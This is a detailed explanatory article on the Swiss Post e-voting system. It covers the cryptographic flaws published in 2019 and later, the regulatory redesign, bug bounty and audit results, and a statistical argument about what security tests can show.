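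The attacker could not choose what the vote turned into. At full size the result is effectively random, and only a tiny fraction of possible numbers are valid Swiss votes, so the altered vote would almost certainly be invalid. The server also had to make its own shuffle produce the chosen *C*, which again required the random number from the voter's device. An attacker who knew which votes supported the other side could still have destroyed just those.

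People would probably have noticed the fraud. According to Swissinfo's *Additional flaw found in Swiss Post e-voting system*, Swiss Post argued here too that the invalid votes would have revealed it.

However, the official checks would still have passed. According to Haines and colleagues, the system put invalid votes in a separate file, and the instructions told auditors to confirm that those votes were invalid, which they would have been. The specification stated only that such errors should "usually" not happen and did not explain what to do if they did. Identifying the cheating server might have required all the servers to reveal their secret keys, which would have put the secrecy of some votes at risk. For write-in votes, where a voter may type any name, nonsense would not even have looked suspicious. Swiss Post's argument therefore covers detection, but not finding the culprit or recovering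 the lost votes.

The researchers supplied two forged decryption proofs that passed the checks, but did not include them in a complete run of shuffling and counting. Lewis and colleagues report that Swiss Post and Scytl later confirmed the analysis.

### The right codes for a vote that does not count

The third flaw did not require a dishonest server. *Addendum to How not to prove your election outcome* (Lewis, Pereira and Teague, 2019) showed that the proofs a voter's device sends with a ballot had the same gap.

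The request for a return code contains the prime for the chosen answer, raised to the card's secret power. To link the vote to the request, the device raises the encrypted vote to the same power and proves that it has done so. It then proves that the result matches the request. The hash in the first proof left out the encrypted vote.

Malware could exploit this by working backwards. It starts with a correct request for the answer the voter chose and forges the proof about the secret power. Then it calculates an "encrypted vote" that fits the forgery but contains nonsense. All the proofs pass, and the voter sees the expected code and confirms.

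This broke individual verifiability, and the attacker was of the kind that the printed codes were designed to catch. The malware could not turn a yes into a no, but it could read the voter's choice and destroy only the votes the attacker wanted gone. Officials would have found the invalid votes only after the shuffle had removed any link to the voters, so nobody could have told those voters to vote again.

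Haines and colleagues describe two further weaknesses in the return codes, one of which affects ballots with several questions. The proofs covered the product of all the codes requested, not each code separately. Malware could therefore change the vote on an important question, request the code the voter expected for it, and shift the mismatch onto a minor question. The researchers were unsure whether this attack was practical, because the servers might refuse to return any codes when one was wrong.

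An attack using the remaining weakness would have left no trace. If someone had rigged the large prime, a dishonest voting server working with malware could have converted the code for no into the code for yes. The researchers found a suitable prime within a few hours on an ordinary laptop. 11⁵⁹² and 53³⁵⁷ leave the same remainder when divided by that prime, so if 11 and 53 stand for yes and no, the server can calculate one code from the other. The voter would have seen the expected code, and the altered vote would have been valid. The auditors' checks would have passed because they did not show which code the server had sent to the voter.

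### How a security proof missed all this

Scytl had a formal security proof for sVote 2.1, which derived a guarantee step by step from stated assumptions. One of these was that the shuffle proof worked. Lewis and colleagues found that this assumption rested on an informal reading of Bayer and Groth's theorem, and that Scytl's proof did not model how the servers made their generators. Bayer and Groth had assumed that nobody knew how the generators were related. Scytl's proof and the theorem could both be correct while the system was flawed, because nobody had shown that the code met that assumption.

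The proofs of decryption and of ballots followed a framework by the cryptographer Ueli Maurer, which is secure when the prover receives the claim being proved from someone else, but in sVote the prover could choose the claim. Scytl's security report also analysed a different decryption proof from the one in the specification and the code. Haines and colleagues thought the version in the report looked correct.

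The hash function itself had a similar mismatch. It joined its inputs together without marking where one ended and the next began, so 31 and 7 produced the same hash as 3 and 17. Security proofs assume that different inputs give different results. The shuffle already used a better hash function, but the library for the other proofs did not.

The trouble with the generators may come partly from the word "independent". Cryptographers use it to mean that nobody knows how one generator is related to another. In probability theory it means only that one random choice does not affect the next, and sVote's generators met that definition. When Haines and colleagues examined other voting software, they found the same unsafe method in several libraries, including a student's extension to a library from Haenni's own group at Bern. They stressed that the libraries' developers understood the issue, and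 that the danger was to people who reused the code without understanding it.

Professional audits had not solved this problem either. Motherboard reported that KPMG had audited the system three times, according to Swiss Post, but that Swiss Post had never published the results. Lewis and colleagues still value formal proofs, because a proof sets out exactly what has to be true for the system to be secure. Someone then has to check that the program meets those conditions, and outsiders can do that only if they can read both the proof and the program.

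### The repair

The generators must be chosen by a method that anyone can repeat and that gives nobody a secret exponent. The usual approach starts from public text, such as the name of the election. A program hashes the text, treats the result as a number and gets a generator by raising it to a fixed power, which is 2 for the kind of prime that sVote used. In the small example, suppose the hash gives 10. Its square is 100, which is 8 modulo 23, the same value of G₁ as before. This time nobody has calculated 8 as a power of 2, and with full-size numbers nobody could work backwards to find the exponent.

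The auditors' software must repeat the calculation, because otherwise a server could keep using its own generators. Swiss Post and Scytl adopted a version of this method from the US government standard FIPS 186-4. Lewis and colleagues considered it appropriate but had not seen the new code. They warned that the large prime also had to come from a repeatable procedure, since a rigged prime could make fraud possible again.

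Putting the entire claim into the hash fixes the proofs of decryption and of ballots. In the decryption example, if a cheater then changed *C*, the challenge would change too, and so would the answer and the *C* needed to pass the check.

Repeatable parameters also block the attack that converted the code for no into the code for yes, but Haines and colleagues did not think this was enough. Four control components and the voting server took part in returning the codes, and the design was supposed to expose cheating by any of them unless all four control components colluded. Nobody had proved that it did, and when Haines and colleagues published their paper, they knew of no change to that part of the system. They had also read only a small fraction of the code, and saw no reason to think that correcting the known flaws would make the rest secure. The Swiss Federal Chancellery later hired an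 expert to examine the rebuilt system, who checked, among other things, for trapdoors in the parameters and for hashes that leave out part of the context.

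## What did the authorities change before e-voting returned?

Until 2019, Swiss Post ordered most of the examinations that its own e-voting system had to pass. The Federal Chancellery now orders them, chooses the experts and publishes their reports. It also rewrote the terms on which outsiders may study the code. E-voting resumed under these rules in June 2023.

### Who had certified the old system

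Under the old rules, each canton had to have an independent body confirm that its e-voting system met the federal requirements. The six examinations covered the cryptographic protocol, the software's functions, the control components, the data centres, resistance to break-ins, and the printing offices. According to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Redesign and relaunch of trials* (2020), the final report of a steering committee of the Confederation and the cantons, the company that supplied the system ordered all of these except the check on the printing offices, which the cantons ordered. The examiners were normally bodies that the Swiss Accreditation Service had approved to issue certificates. According to Boing Boing's *A critical flaw in Switzerland's e-voting system is a microcosm of everything* (2019), Swiss Post brought in KPMG.

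A canton had to pass stricter examinations to let more than 30 or 50 per cent of its electorate vote online. Scytl recorded in a timeline shown at the Swiss Cyber Storm conference (2017) that the Swiss Post system had reached the 50 per cent level that year. The cantons were then using sVote 1.0, which already contained the flaw that let malware show voters the right codes for a vote that would not count.

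The experts who reviewed sVote 1.0 for the Chancellery in 2019 judged Swiss Post's operations favourably but found further vulnerabilities in the system. An auditor can check whether a data centre is run securely against established standards, but no comparable standard existed for e-voting protocols.

The steering committee concluded that certification had not been effective enough and that Swiss Post's development process had severe shortcomings. It emphasized that the examiners were not independent of the companies they examined. Its evidence was the flaws the examiners had missed, but they could equally have missed them because they lacked cryptographic expertise. The redesign changed both who commissioned the examinations and what kind of examiner carried them out, so it is impossible to tell from the Swiss experience which change mattered more.

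### Buying the code and consulting the experts

In June 2019 the Federal Council told the Chancellery to redesign the trials together with the cantons. The number of cantons offering e-voting had fallen from fourteen in June 2015 to ten in February 2019, and by late 2020 only a handful wanted to resume soon. The authorities had hoped for several competing systems, but only Swiss Post's remained.

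Swiss Post bought Scytl's rights in spring 2020, which allowed it to develop the system independently. According to Cortier, Debant and Gaudry's *A privacy attack on the SwissPost e-voting system*, Swiss Post then fixed the problems found in 2019 and greatly improved the structure of the code and documents, but the system "still carries the heritage of its Scytl ancestor".

Meanwhile the Chancellery consulted computer scientists, cryptographers and political scientists. In February 2020 it sent them a questionnaire of about 60 questions. The pandemic prevented the planned workshops, so the experts debated on a moderated online platform from May to July. They wrote more than 700 contributions, which all participants could see and answer. Swiss Post attended the meetings of the task force that ran the process but took no part in its decisions.

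The experts thought certification was useful for operating data centres but not crucial elsewhere. They advised the authorities to choose examiners for their expertise and to have cryptographers look at the code and operations as well as the protocol. They opposed non-disclosure agreements and wanted a permanent bug bounty to replace the one-off intrusion test and pay for errors found in the code and documents. The steering committee adopted most of this advice but kept an intrusion test as part of the bounty.

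The committee moved more slowly on making the components' software independent. The experts considered this a basic condition of trustworthiness, because if different control components and verifiers ran different software, one defect could not disable them all. The committee planned to study the question within two years of the restart and, depending on the result, make a change about five years after the restart.

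The committee also left the system provider, Swiss Post, in charge of the bounty. The experts had wanted the Confederation or an independent committee to supervise it. Swiss Post still rates the flaws in its own system and sets the rewards, although the authorities can see every report and Swiss Post's reply. The committee suggested considering an appeal route for participants who disagree.

### Publishing in stages

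In 2019, Swiss Post released its code 18 days before the intrusion test began. From early 2021, it published a beta version of the new system in stages so that experts could comment while developers were still working on it. Later that year it released most of the remaining code, about 150,000 lines in all, according to Swiss Post's *The source code of the future e-voting system is publicly accessible*. An evaluation commissioned by the company rated the system 4.4 out of 5 for how easily outsiders could audit it.

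In 2020 Swiss Post opened its bounty programme privately to a limited group, which grew to nearly 800 participants. The public programme started when Swiss Post published the source code.

### What the 2022 rules require

The Federal Council consulted on the new rules from April to August 2021. Most respondents welcomed their main features, but some questioned how they divided responsibilities and whether they should require an open-source licence. The Chancellery's new ordinance on electronic voting, dated 25 May 2022, came into force on 1 July, together with changes to the Ordinance on Political Rights. The rules now allow only completely verifiable systems, which a canton previously needed only if it wanted to admit its whole electorate.

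Article 3 of the ordinance, as published by the Federal Chancellery, requires documentation detailed enough that the procedures "can be checked and understood". Article 11 lists what a canton must have published, including the code and specifications, instructions for running the system at home, descriptions of known flaws, and "evidence that the machine-readable programmes were generated from the published software source code". Widely used third-party software, such as operating systems, is exempt from publication. *Examination of the Swiss Internet voting system* (Adamiste, 2026), a review for the Chancellery, reproduces Article 11.

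Article 13 requires a bug bounty as part of public scrutiny. The body that runs it must publish the reports it receives, its assessment of them and what it did in response. The Federal Chancellery explains that rewards should also go to suggestions that help security indirectly, for example by making the code easier to read, because readers find more errors in clear code.

The intrusion test can be less frequent than yearly or run permanently, as the Chancellery's commentary calls only for "a recurring internet test". In 2020 the steering committee estimated that the bounty programme would cost 55,000 to 70,000 francs a year with a recurring test and 550,000 to 650,000 with a permanent one, excluding rewards. Swiss Post runs limited tests, and its bounty page lists one each summer from 2023 to 2025.

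The limits on the share of voters who could use e-voting used to depend on how secure a system was, and the Federal Council could have opened a completely verifiable system to everybody. The revised Ordinance on Political Rights instead limits every system to 30 per cent of a canton's electorate and 10 per cent of the national electorate. Use had never come close to the national limit, peaking at just under 2.5 per cent of voters living in Switzerland in February 2019.

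Most of the consulted experts supported limits to reduce risk, but they split about evenly on whether limits build trust. Some thought small trials would build acceptance over time. Others thought limits had no effect on trust, or might even make the system seem unreliable.

### New terms for researchers

The terms of the 2019 access agreement had led some of the most capable critics to use an unofficial copy of the code. The new ordinance regulates many of the disputed points, so Swiss Post can no longer decide them by contract.

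| Clause | Terms in 2019 | Terms since the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Individuals had to register and accept a contract; employees acting for their employer could not | Anyone can download the material anonymously; a reporter gives personal details only to receive a reward |
| Publishing a flaw | Not until 45 days after the last message about it, and the owners could extend this | Swiss Post asks for up to 90 days if it rates the flaw high or critical |
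| Penalties | Binding contract with the owners | Legal action only for commercial use or use in a live system |
| Scope | Rewards only for attacks on the test servers | Rewards for flaws in the code, specification and protocol all year, and for attacks on the servers during tests |
| Top reward | CHF 50,000 | CHF 250,000 at launch, later listed as €230,000 |
| Academic freedom | A right to publish studies, limited by the contract and a promise not to harm the owners' reputation | A right to discuss and quote the material; Swiss Post undertakes to respect academic freedom |

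The new waiting period can be longer than the old one, but the consequences of ignoring it have changed. Under Article 12 of the ordinance, the owner of the code may ask researchers to hold back a finding but may not take them to court for publishing it. Swiss Post can refuse a reward to anyone who breaks its disclosure rules and exclude them from the programme, so it still has some influence, but only over researchers who want the money.

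People who attack the servers during a test have separate protection. Swiss Post treats attacks within the rules as authorised access under the Swiss Penal Code's articles on hacking. If someone else brings a case against a participant who kept to the rules, Swiss Post promises to tell the authorities that the participant followed them.

The rewards now also fit the kind of flaw found in 2019. People can earn one without carrying out a successful attack, and the highest band, €70,000 to €230,000, covers manipulation of the count that neither voters nor auditors would notice, which the flaw in the shuffle proof could have allowed.

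Some of the old exclusions remain. Swiss Post does not pay for attacks that deceive staff, overload the servers or break the assumptions in the ordinance, for example by corrupting all four control components. Infiltrating a printing office is excluded for the same reason, although the company added the source code of its print service to the programme in May 2025. Under its *Information on the Code of Conduct*, Swiss Post also reserves its copyright and patent rights. The consulted experts had preferred an open-source licence so that others could reuse and develop the cryptographic parts, and the steering committee wanted one for future systems. However, the ordinance does not require one.

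### Examiners chosen by the Chancellery

The bounty depends on volunteers, who choose what to look at. To make sure that someone examines every part, the Chancellery runs the independent examination, which reorganised the six old checks into four areas:

1. **The cryptographic protocol.** Cryptographers check whether the design and its security proofs meet the ordinance.
2. **The system software.** This combines the old checks on the software's functions and on the control components.
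3. **Infrastructure and operation.** Examiners look at Swiss Post's data centres, the cantons' procedures and the printing offices.
4. **Resistance to break-ins.** Security specialists try to get into the infrastructure.

The body that orders an examination also pays for it, and the Confederation orders them in all four areas. It expected one-off costs of about 1.25 million francs in 2021 and 2022, with the examinations among the largest items. Only one old-style certificate remains, covering the security management of Swiss Post's data centres under the international standard ISO 27001. The cantons are still responsible for it, and the steering committee decided that the system provider would continue to commission it.

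The Chancellery must publish the examination results that bear on approval, along with the examined organisation's reply if the organisation wants it published. It may withhold sensitive documents but should then summarise the relevant parts. The examiners must be independent of whoever they examine. The Chancellery, their client, is less detached because it writes the rules, approves each use of e-voting and coordinates the project nationally. The experts had named an independent committee as an alternative client.

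New versions of the system are examined again. Adamiste's employer, Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland (formerly SCRT), which judged the hackers' reports in 2019, examined how release 1.5 affected four cantons. The firm read Swiss Post's release notes, selected 27 requirements that the changes might affect, and gathered evidence from the cantons through documents and interviews. It rated each problem as a failure, a partial failure or a potential improvement. The examiners assumed that people answered honestly and that the measures described on paper existed, and they did not check on site.

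In July 2021 the Chancellery commissioned experts to examine the new system. Three of them, Thomas Haines, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague, had helped to expose flaws in the old one. They reviewed the protocol and found the specification much better than in 2019 but still incomplete, and they continued to find ways to attack the system.

Teague and her colleagues had reported one of these in March 2021, before the examination began. The servers checked that a message carried a valid signature, but not that it came from the right sender, so a dishonest control component with its own valid key could have impersonated the one honest component that the guarantee depends on. Checks that Swiss Post had not yet published would have caught the attack. Swiss Post then added a manual check of the certificates, but the three researchers found in 2022 that the underlying weakness was still in the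 code.

The control components' records could also disagree. Suppose a voter confirms a vote and three components record this, but a dishonest fourth computes its part of the final code, passes it on secretly and records nothing. The voter still receives the correct code. The same records could result if a voter had rejected the codes and malware had then tried to guess the confirmation code, so nobody could tell from the records alone whether to count the vote. The examiners wanted the specification to settle such cases in advance, because after a real election the authorities would be under pressure not to repeat the vote. According to Adamiste, release 1.5 added a "dispute resolver", which detects and settles such disagreements at the start of the count.

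The three also criticised the draft ordinance, writing that it increasingly matched the design of Swiss Post's own protocol and that a competitor would gain nothing by offering a safer system. They suggested grading systems so that cantons could compare them. Even so, they called the Swiss rules world-leading and urged the authorities to take their time, since the purpose of a good examination is to refuse systems that fall short. They published their review's unwelcome results even though the Chancellery had paid for it.

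### How findings become conditions

Swissinfo's *Government to run audit on Swiss Post e-voting system* reported at the start of the examination that the government would decide whether e-voting went ahead. The examiners have no vote in that decision. SwissCommunity reported that after the first round, Swiss Post had to improve the system and submit it to another independent review before the trials could resume.

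Not every fault leads the authorities to withdraw e-voting. The steering committee wanted them to weigh the risk of each fault against the risks of withdrawing it, which would shut out some voters abroad and push others towards postal voting. The consulted experts accepted this for small risks, but advised against tolerating errors in the cryptographic protocol or the code that implements it.

Improvements that can wait go into a published plan with deadlines and responsibilities. One entry concerned voters who might overlook or misunderstand the step of checking their return codes. To address this, release 1.5 separated that step from the one where voters type in the confirmation code, and matched the website's layout to the printed card.

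### Licences since 2023

The Federal Council granted the first new licences on 3 March 2023, to Basel-Stadt, St Gallen and Thurgau. Swiss Post's *Online voting and elections* states that they covered part of each canton's electorate from June 2023 until May 2025. In August 2023 the council also allowed the three cantons to use e-voting in the National Council elections of 22 October. Graubünden received a licence that November. The later licences that the Swiss Federal Chancellery lists for 2025 run to the vote of 6 June 2027.

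Because the Chancellery also authorises each ballot separately, it could respond quickly to the failed count in Basel-Stadt in March 2026. St Gallen, Graubünden and Thurgau had to review their procedures before the next vote. PCtipp's *Zulassungen für die Abstimmung vom 14. Juni 2026 erteilt* (2026) reported that the three cantons added other types of storage device and tightened their checklists, after which the Chancellery authorised them for the 14 June vote. The article attributed the failure to Basel-Stadt's handling of PIN-protected USB sticks, not to Swiss Post's system. Basel-Stadt, where e-voting is suspended until the end of 2026, promised an outside analysis.

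Two cantons that offered e-voting before 2019 have since returned to it. Lucerne, which used Geneva's system until that year, received a licence in June 2026 that runs until the end of November 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Kanton Luzern darf elektronisches Abstimmen testen* (2026). The canton started with voters abroad and plans to add six communes in 2028, which would extend access to about a quarter of its electorate. It will evaluate the trial by 2029, and its parliament can then decide whether to continue, according to Swissinfo's *Luzern will E-Voting schrittweise ausweiten*. Neuchâtel received a licence in September 2026 that runs until the vote of 26 November 2028. It covers up to 32,366 residents and about 7,200 citizens abroad, according to Blick.

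Graubünden plans the largest expansion so far. From 28 February 2027, e-voting will be available in 48 of its 100 communes, home to about 66 per cent of the canton's electorate, according to Inside IT. That is more than double the 30 per cent limit, but cantons may stay within the limit by requiring people to register. Only 10,595 people had registered for the vote of November 2026.

In November 2026 Cash, a Swiss financial news site, reported that the telecoms company Swisscom had won a tender to process public information, such as ballot questions, dates and candidates' details, in its Swiss data centres from 2028. Swiss Post will keep the electronic ballot boxes and the systems that protect verifiability and secrecy, and it remains the cantons' only contractual partner. Swiss Post had previously told the cantons that it outsourced no part of the work. Since the Chancellery's rules require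 examiners to cover every element of the infrastructure, the independent examination should also cover Swisscom's data centres.

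## What have the tests since 2021 found, and what could they not find?

People who read the rebuilt system's code and documents have found its most serious flaws, while hackers who attacked copies of its servers have found few faults, most of them minor. In March 2026, more than 2,000 people lost their votes because the Canton of Basel-Stadt could not open its electronic ballot box. The equipment that failed was not part of any public test.

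### The record so far

Swiss Post ran the first bug bounty for the new system privately, inviting more than 1,500 people and receiving 39 reports over nine months. According to its *Results from the private bug bounty programme*, Swiss Post paid €49,450 for nine of the reports, including €47,500 for two on the cryptography. The other seven paid reports concerned problems such as weak encryption settings on the test site and an insecure software library in the code.

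Since 2022 Swiss Post has held an intrusion test every summer alongside the public bounty. The table shows the private round, four of the intrusion tests and two quarterly updates from the public bounty.

| When | Channel | Reports | Accepted | Most serious finding | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine months to 2021 | Private bounty | 39 | 9 (3 more under review) | Attacks on vote secrecy and individual verifiability | €49,450 |
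| Aug–Sept 2022 | Intrusion test | 2 | 1 | Low | CHF 500 |
| July–Sept 2023 | Public bounty | 19 | 8 (7 more under review) | High | €18,500 |
| June–July 2024 | Intrusion test | 4 | 1 | Low | CHF 4,500 |
| July–Aug 2025 | Intrusion test | 26 | 16, of which 1 paid | Low | €500 |
| July–Sept 2025 | Public bounty | 103 | 5 (14 more under review) | Low | €4,500 |
| July 2026 | Intrusion test | 85 | 6 | High | About CHF 38,000 |

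Some of these findings had no bearing on security. Swiss Post's *Hackers put e-voting system to the test* (2022) describes the 2022 finding as an idea for streamlining the voting portal. According to Swiss Post's *The key facts about the 2024 e-voting hacker test* (2024), the 2024 finding improved communication between servers, and two-thirds of the reward was a bonus for submitting the first confirmed report.

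The tester who earned €500 in 2025 had noticed that someone could block a voting card by repeating a failed login five times. Swiss Post replied in *Results from the 2025 public intrusion test* (2025) that it had designed the system this way. An attacker would first have to guess a value derived from the 24-character code printed on the voter's sheet, so Swiss Post promised only to make the specification clearer.

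The July 2026 test produced more findings. Stefan Dauner, a spokesman for Swiss Post, reported in *Hacker test passed* (2026) that one high-severity finding could have affected the availability of the voting server, but not the votes already cast. Another finding was of medium severity and four were low.

The public bounty has drawn a different kind of report. Its high-rated flaw of 2023 was in how the software kept simultaneous commands separate. Florian Moser, an IT security expert who has worked extensively on e-voting, reported it on the public site where Swiss Post keeps its code, according to Swiss Post's *Results from the bug bounty programme, update 22 September 2023* (2023). In the same period, Ben Smyth earned rewards for criticising the definitions in Swiss Post's security proofs, although he had not found an attack.

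By 2025 the public bounty was attracting far more reports, most of which Swiss Post rejected. Its *Results from the bug bounty programme, update 30 September 2025* (2025) counts 84 rejections out of 103 reports. One of the five accepted reports came from that summer's intrusion test. Another reader spotted an access token for one of Swiss Post's internal tools that staff had accidentally left in a published script.

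### Why the attack counts mean little

Swiss Post usually announces the results of an intrusion test with a large number. In 2022, when hackers sent in two reports, Swiss Post said that around 3,400 hackers had made 60,000 attacks, and Nicole Burth, then head of its communication services, commented "the more, the better".

In 2024, Swiss Post logged 6,923 internet addresses and classed 9,665 requests as attempted attacks, but only 146 addresses made more than 50 attacks each. If the total and the per-address counts cover the same kind of request, those 146 addresses made at least three-quarters of the attacks.

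The number of IP addresses doesn't show how many people took part, because one tester can use many addresses and everyone in an office may share one. An "attack" may not be a considered attempt to break in either, since a script can send the same probe thousands of times. Repeating a probe that doesn't work reveals almost nothing new about the system.

The number of addresses also had little to do with the number of reports. The 2024 test had the most addresses of the last three years but brought in only four reports. The 2025 test had 2,600 addresses and 26 reports, and the 2026 test had 5,479 addresses and 85 reports.

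### A ballot box with one vote in it

Véronique Cortier, Alexandre Debant and Pierrick Gaudry, of the French computer science laboratory LORIA, studied the published protocol without attacking any server. They showed how dishonest servers could learn how a person of their choice had voted. Swiss Post paid them €40,000, most of its payout for the private round.

Their attack exploited two practical choices. To keep the control components simple and fast, Swiss Post had left the checking of shuffle proofs to the auditors. The auditors looked at the data before the first component began, and before and after the last one. The system also handled many ballot boxes at once, because the authorities publish results for small areas.

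Suppose that the attackers want to know how Alice voted, and that they control the voting server and every control component except the second:

1. The voting server, which knows whose ballot is whose, points out Alice's encrypted vote. The first component puts a copy of it in an extra ballot box of its own.
2. The second component is honest. It shuffles every box it receives, including the extra one, and removes its layer of encryption.
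3. The third component does the same, then takes out the extra box before the auditors see the data.
4. The auditors find nothing wrong, so the electoral board releases its share of the key to the last component, which decrypts the real boxes and, in secret, Alice's.

Shuffling hides a vote among other votes, so it gives no protection to a vote that is alone in its box. The attackers could add one box for each person they wanted to spy on, and nobody would notice until the extra work slowed the count. The attack could have worked even if the third component was honest, because all messages between the components passed through the voting server.

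The attack violated federal rules, which required votes to stay secret as long as one control component was honest. Swiss Post had security proofs for the protocol, but they modelled a single election with a single ballot box. The proofs for the 2019 system had also described a slightly different system from the one in use. Cortier and colleagues recommended that each component check for itself that the votes it decrypts are a valid shuffle of the original ones. Swiss Post lists the flaw as fixed.

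Thomas Haines earned the rest of the €47,500 for finding a flaw in how the system built the table of return codes. The flaw let an attacker recover the set of possible codes for a ballot, and Swiss Post has fixed it too.

Intrusion testers could not have found either flaw by attacking the servers from outside. The secrecy attack, for example, needs an attacker who already runs several of them.

### What examiners with more access found

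The Swiss Federal Chancellery's examiners often have more time and better access than volunteers. Its *Examination of systems* lists ten rounds of reports published between April 2022 and May 2026.

Haines delivered one of these reviews, *Final Report on Releases 1.4.0 to 1.4.3* (2024), eight days after the 2024 intrusion test closed. It showed that an attacker could remove entire ballot boxes from the result without detection, even though an honest control component treated them as boxes to be counted. The flaw had been in the system for several years, so the cantons had used software containing it since trials resumed in 2023. Version 1.4.3 checks that all the components hold the same description of the election, and Haines links this check to the flaw.

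A recent change had also introduced a flaw similar to the one that Cortier and colleagues had exploited, even though that one had been fixed. It let an attacker get an honest component to shuffle and decrypt only some of the confirmed votes in a ballot box. The auditors would have noticed, and Swiss Post has since corrected the flaw.

Haines also found a gap in Swiss Post's mathematical proof that votes stay secret. Such a proof shows that anyone who could break the system could also break the underlying encryption, which experts believe is infeasible. In this proof, the honest component used a secret key that it could not have had at that point in the argument. Haines believed the system did keep votes secret, but the proof did not show it.

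For this and other reasons, Haines concluded that the system did not meet the ordinance's requirements for clear specifications and proven security. He saw the logic of delaying repairs, since a planned redesign would make much of that work obsolete. Swiss Post intended to use the new version from the vote of 22 September 2024.

The reports of January 2026 covered a larger set of changes. In *Final Report on Releases 1.5.0, 1.5.1, and 1.5.2* (2026), Haines and Olivier Pereira wrote that the changes exceeded 100,000 lines and that they had examined only the parts that seemed important. They found a weakness in individual verifiability for complex ballots, which officials would notice during the count. Swiss Post's security proof did not cover it. Most of the problems they had raised in earlier rounds were still open, and Swiss Post planned to deal with them in version 2.0.

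The examiners also mistakenly reported a vulnerability in the new dispute resolver, then realised that they had misunderstood a step the specification had not described clearly. Vague documents can therefore produce false alarms as well as hide real errors. In *Rolling Re-Evaluation of the Swiss Post e-Voting System* (2025), Aleksander Essex of Western University in Canada reviewed the small changes between versions 1.5.1 and 1.5.2 and identified no new issues.

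#### Behind the firewall

Orange Cyberdefense's *E-voting 1.5.2.2 Security Audit Report* (2026) describes a weakness that someone attacking from the internet would not normally see. The commissioned team of security engineers had the source code, a test copy of the system and 15 working days. They noticed in the code that the voting server would carry out many administrative commands without checking who had sent them. When they tried the commands, a web application firewall, a filter in front of the server, blocked every one.

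The engineers then asked Swiss Post to switch the filter off. Without logging in, they could list voting cards' ID numbers, see which cards people had already used, and block a card so its owner could no longer vote online. An attacker who got past the filter could have blocked every card and stopped the electronic vote.

Orange Cyberdefense's engineers also changed the text of the voting portal and inserted an image hosted on their own computer. Each time a voter opened the page, that computer received the voter's internet address and approximate time of voting. The company rated the overall risk as low because its engineers could not get round the filter. They still recommended that the server check permissions itself, because a later fault in the filter would leave it unprotected.

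The public intrusion test uses a copy of the production environment, including the filter. Hackers could have sent thousands of requests to these commands and had them all refused, and Swiss Post would have counted each one as an attack the system had withstood.

Another audit, Orange Cyberdefense's *E-voting 1.5.3.2 Security Audit Report* (2026), appeared at the end of April. After another 15 days of work, the engineers found no fault in the voting portal, but while troubleshooting their own installation they found a flaw in the program cantonal staff use on the computer that connects to Swiss Post's server. The program passed whatever an operator typed into a network setting directly to the operating system. A dishonest operator could use this to run any command, such as one to block voting cards or alter the files on the USB stick that staff carry between machines.

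Orange Cyberdefense rated this risk low as well, because the attacker would need a privileged position and the design does not rely on that computer for the secrecy or correctness of votes. It also noted that the flaw might let one operator bypass the rule that two people must work together. Orange Cyberdefense's earlier audit, *E-voting 1.4.5.1 / 1.4.5.2*, ended three days before the 2025 public test began. It too rated the risk from the operators' software higher than the risk from outsiders, whether or not they had a voting card.

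#### Six people and four servers

In September 2025 Stéphane Adamiste's team visited one of the data centres where Swiss Post keeps the four control components, at least one of which has to be trustworthy. All six responsible staff members had access to all four components. The log of the most recent physical work on the machines listed only one name, although the ordinance requires a second person to be present.

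Adamiste reported these as failures to meet the ordinance, in an audit that otherwise found a high level of compliance. If six people can each reach all four servers, the servers are less independent than the design assumes, because in principle an attacker might need to corrupt only one of the six. From 7 October Swiss Post barred anyone from reaching the machines alone, and it gave each component a rack with its own lock and a separate safe for the key. The auditors accepted the changes after reading a report on them.

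Neither people reading the published code nor hackers outside the building could have seen this problem. The audit was also limited, because the team visited only one room and otherwise relied on documents and interviews, as it did when it reviewed the cantons.

Overall, cryptographers found the flaws that threatened secrecy or the count, and they did so by reading. Commissioned engineers and auditors found the weaknesses in Swiss Post's and the cantons' operations because they had access that the public lacks. There are few such people. Haines found or helped to find weaknesses in 2019, 2021, 2024 and 2026.

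### What a passed test proves

Simple arithmetic shows why a few specialists can be worth more than thousands of hackers. Suppose that a system contains a particular flaw, and that tester *i* would find it with probability p_i. If the testers work independently, the chance that all of them miss it is

Π(1 − p_i) = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If three specialists each have a 0.6 probability of finding the flaw, it survives with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, or 6.4 per cent. A thousand testers with no access to the part of the system that contains the flaw would all miss it. If each of the thousand had one chance in a thousand of finding it, the flaw would survive with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent.

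The result also determines how much a passed test should change anyone's mind. Say that, before the test, an official thought it equally likely that the flaw existed or did not. After the three specialists have searched and found nothing, the probability that it exists falls to

(0.5 × 0.064) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.064) ≈ 0.06

Because the thousand testers could not reach the flaw, the probability that it exists is still 0.5 after their tests. The official has learnt something about other flaws that those testers could have found, such as badly configured servers.

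The formula assumes that the testers' chances of success are unrelated, which is often untrue. They may have the same training or tools, or rely on the same misleading document. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the flaw lies where none of the three specialists would look, and that otherwise each independently has a 75 per cent chance of finding it. Each specialist still has a 60 per cent chance of success (0.8 × 0.75). But the chance that all three miss the flaw is now about 21 per cent (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25³), more than three times as high as before. A fourth specialist with the same habits would barely reduce it.

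This is why access and variety matter more than the number of participants. Swiss Post seems to have moved in this direction in 2026, when it let 20 selected testers examine the system in greater detail than the rest. It confirmed six findings that year and one in 2024, although participants had connected from more internet addresses in the earlier test. The extra access could plausibly explain the increase, but Dauner did not say which testers made the six findings, and the software had also changed since 2024.

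### How many flaws remain

When people look for flaws independently, the overlap in their findings can help estimate how many flaws nobody has found. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way. They catch some, mark and release them, and see what share of the next catch is marked.

Suppose one reader finds 10 flaws and another finds 8, with 4 on both lists. The second reader found 4 of the first reader's 10, which suggests that this reader finds about 40 per cent of all flaws. If 8 flaws are 40 per cent of the total, the total is about 20. Together the two readers have found 14, so about 6 remain. If they had only 1 flaw in common, the same calculation would give a total of 80, of which they would have found 17.

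Such estimates are rough. Obvious flaws turn up on everyone's list, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate of remaining flaws too low. If the readers divide the system between them, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high.

Several groups independently found the 2019 shuffle flaw, but the flaw that allowed someone to remove ballot boxes survived several years of public code, bounties and commissioned reviews before Haines reported it. That it escaped several capable readers for so long suggests that similar flaws may remain. Haines wrote in the same review that "we continue to discover new problems".

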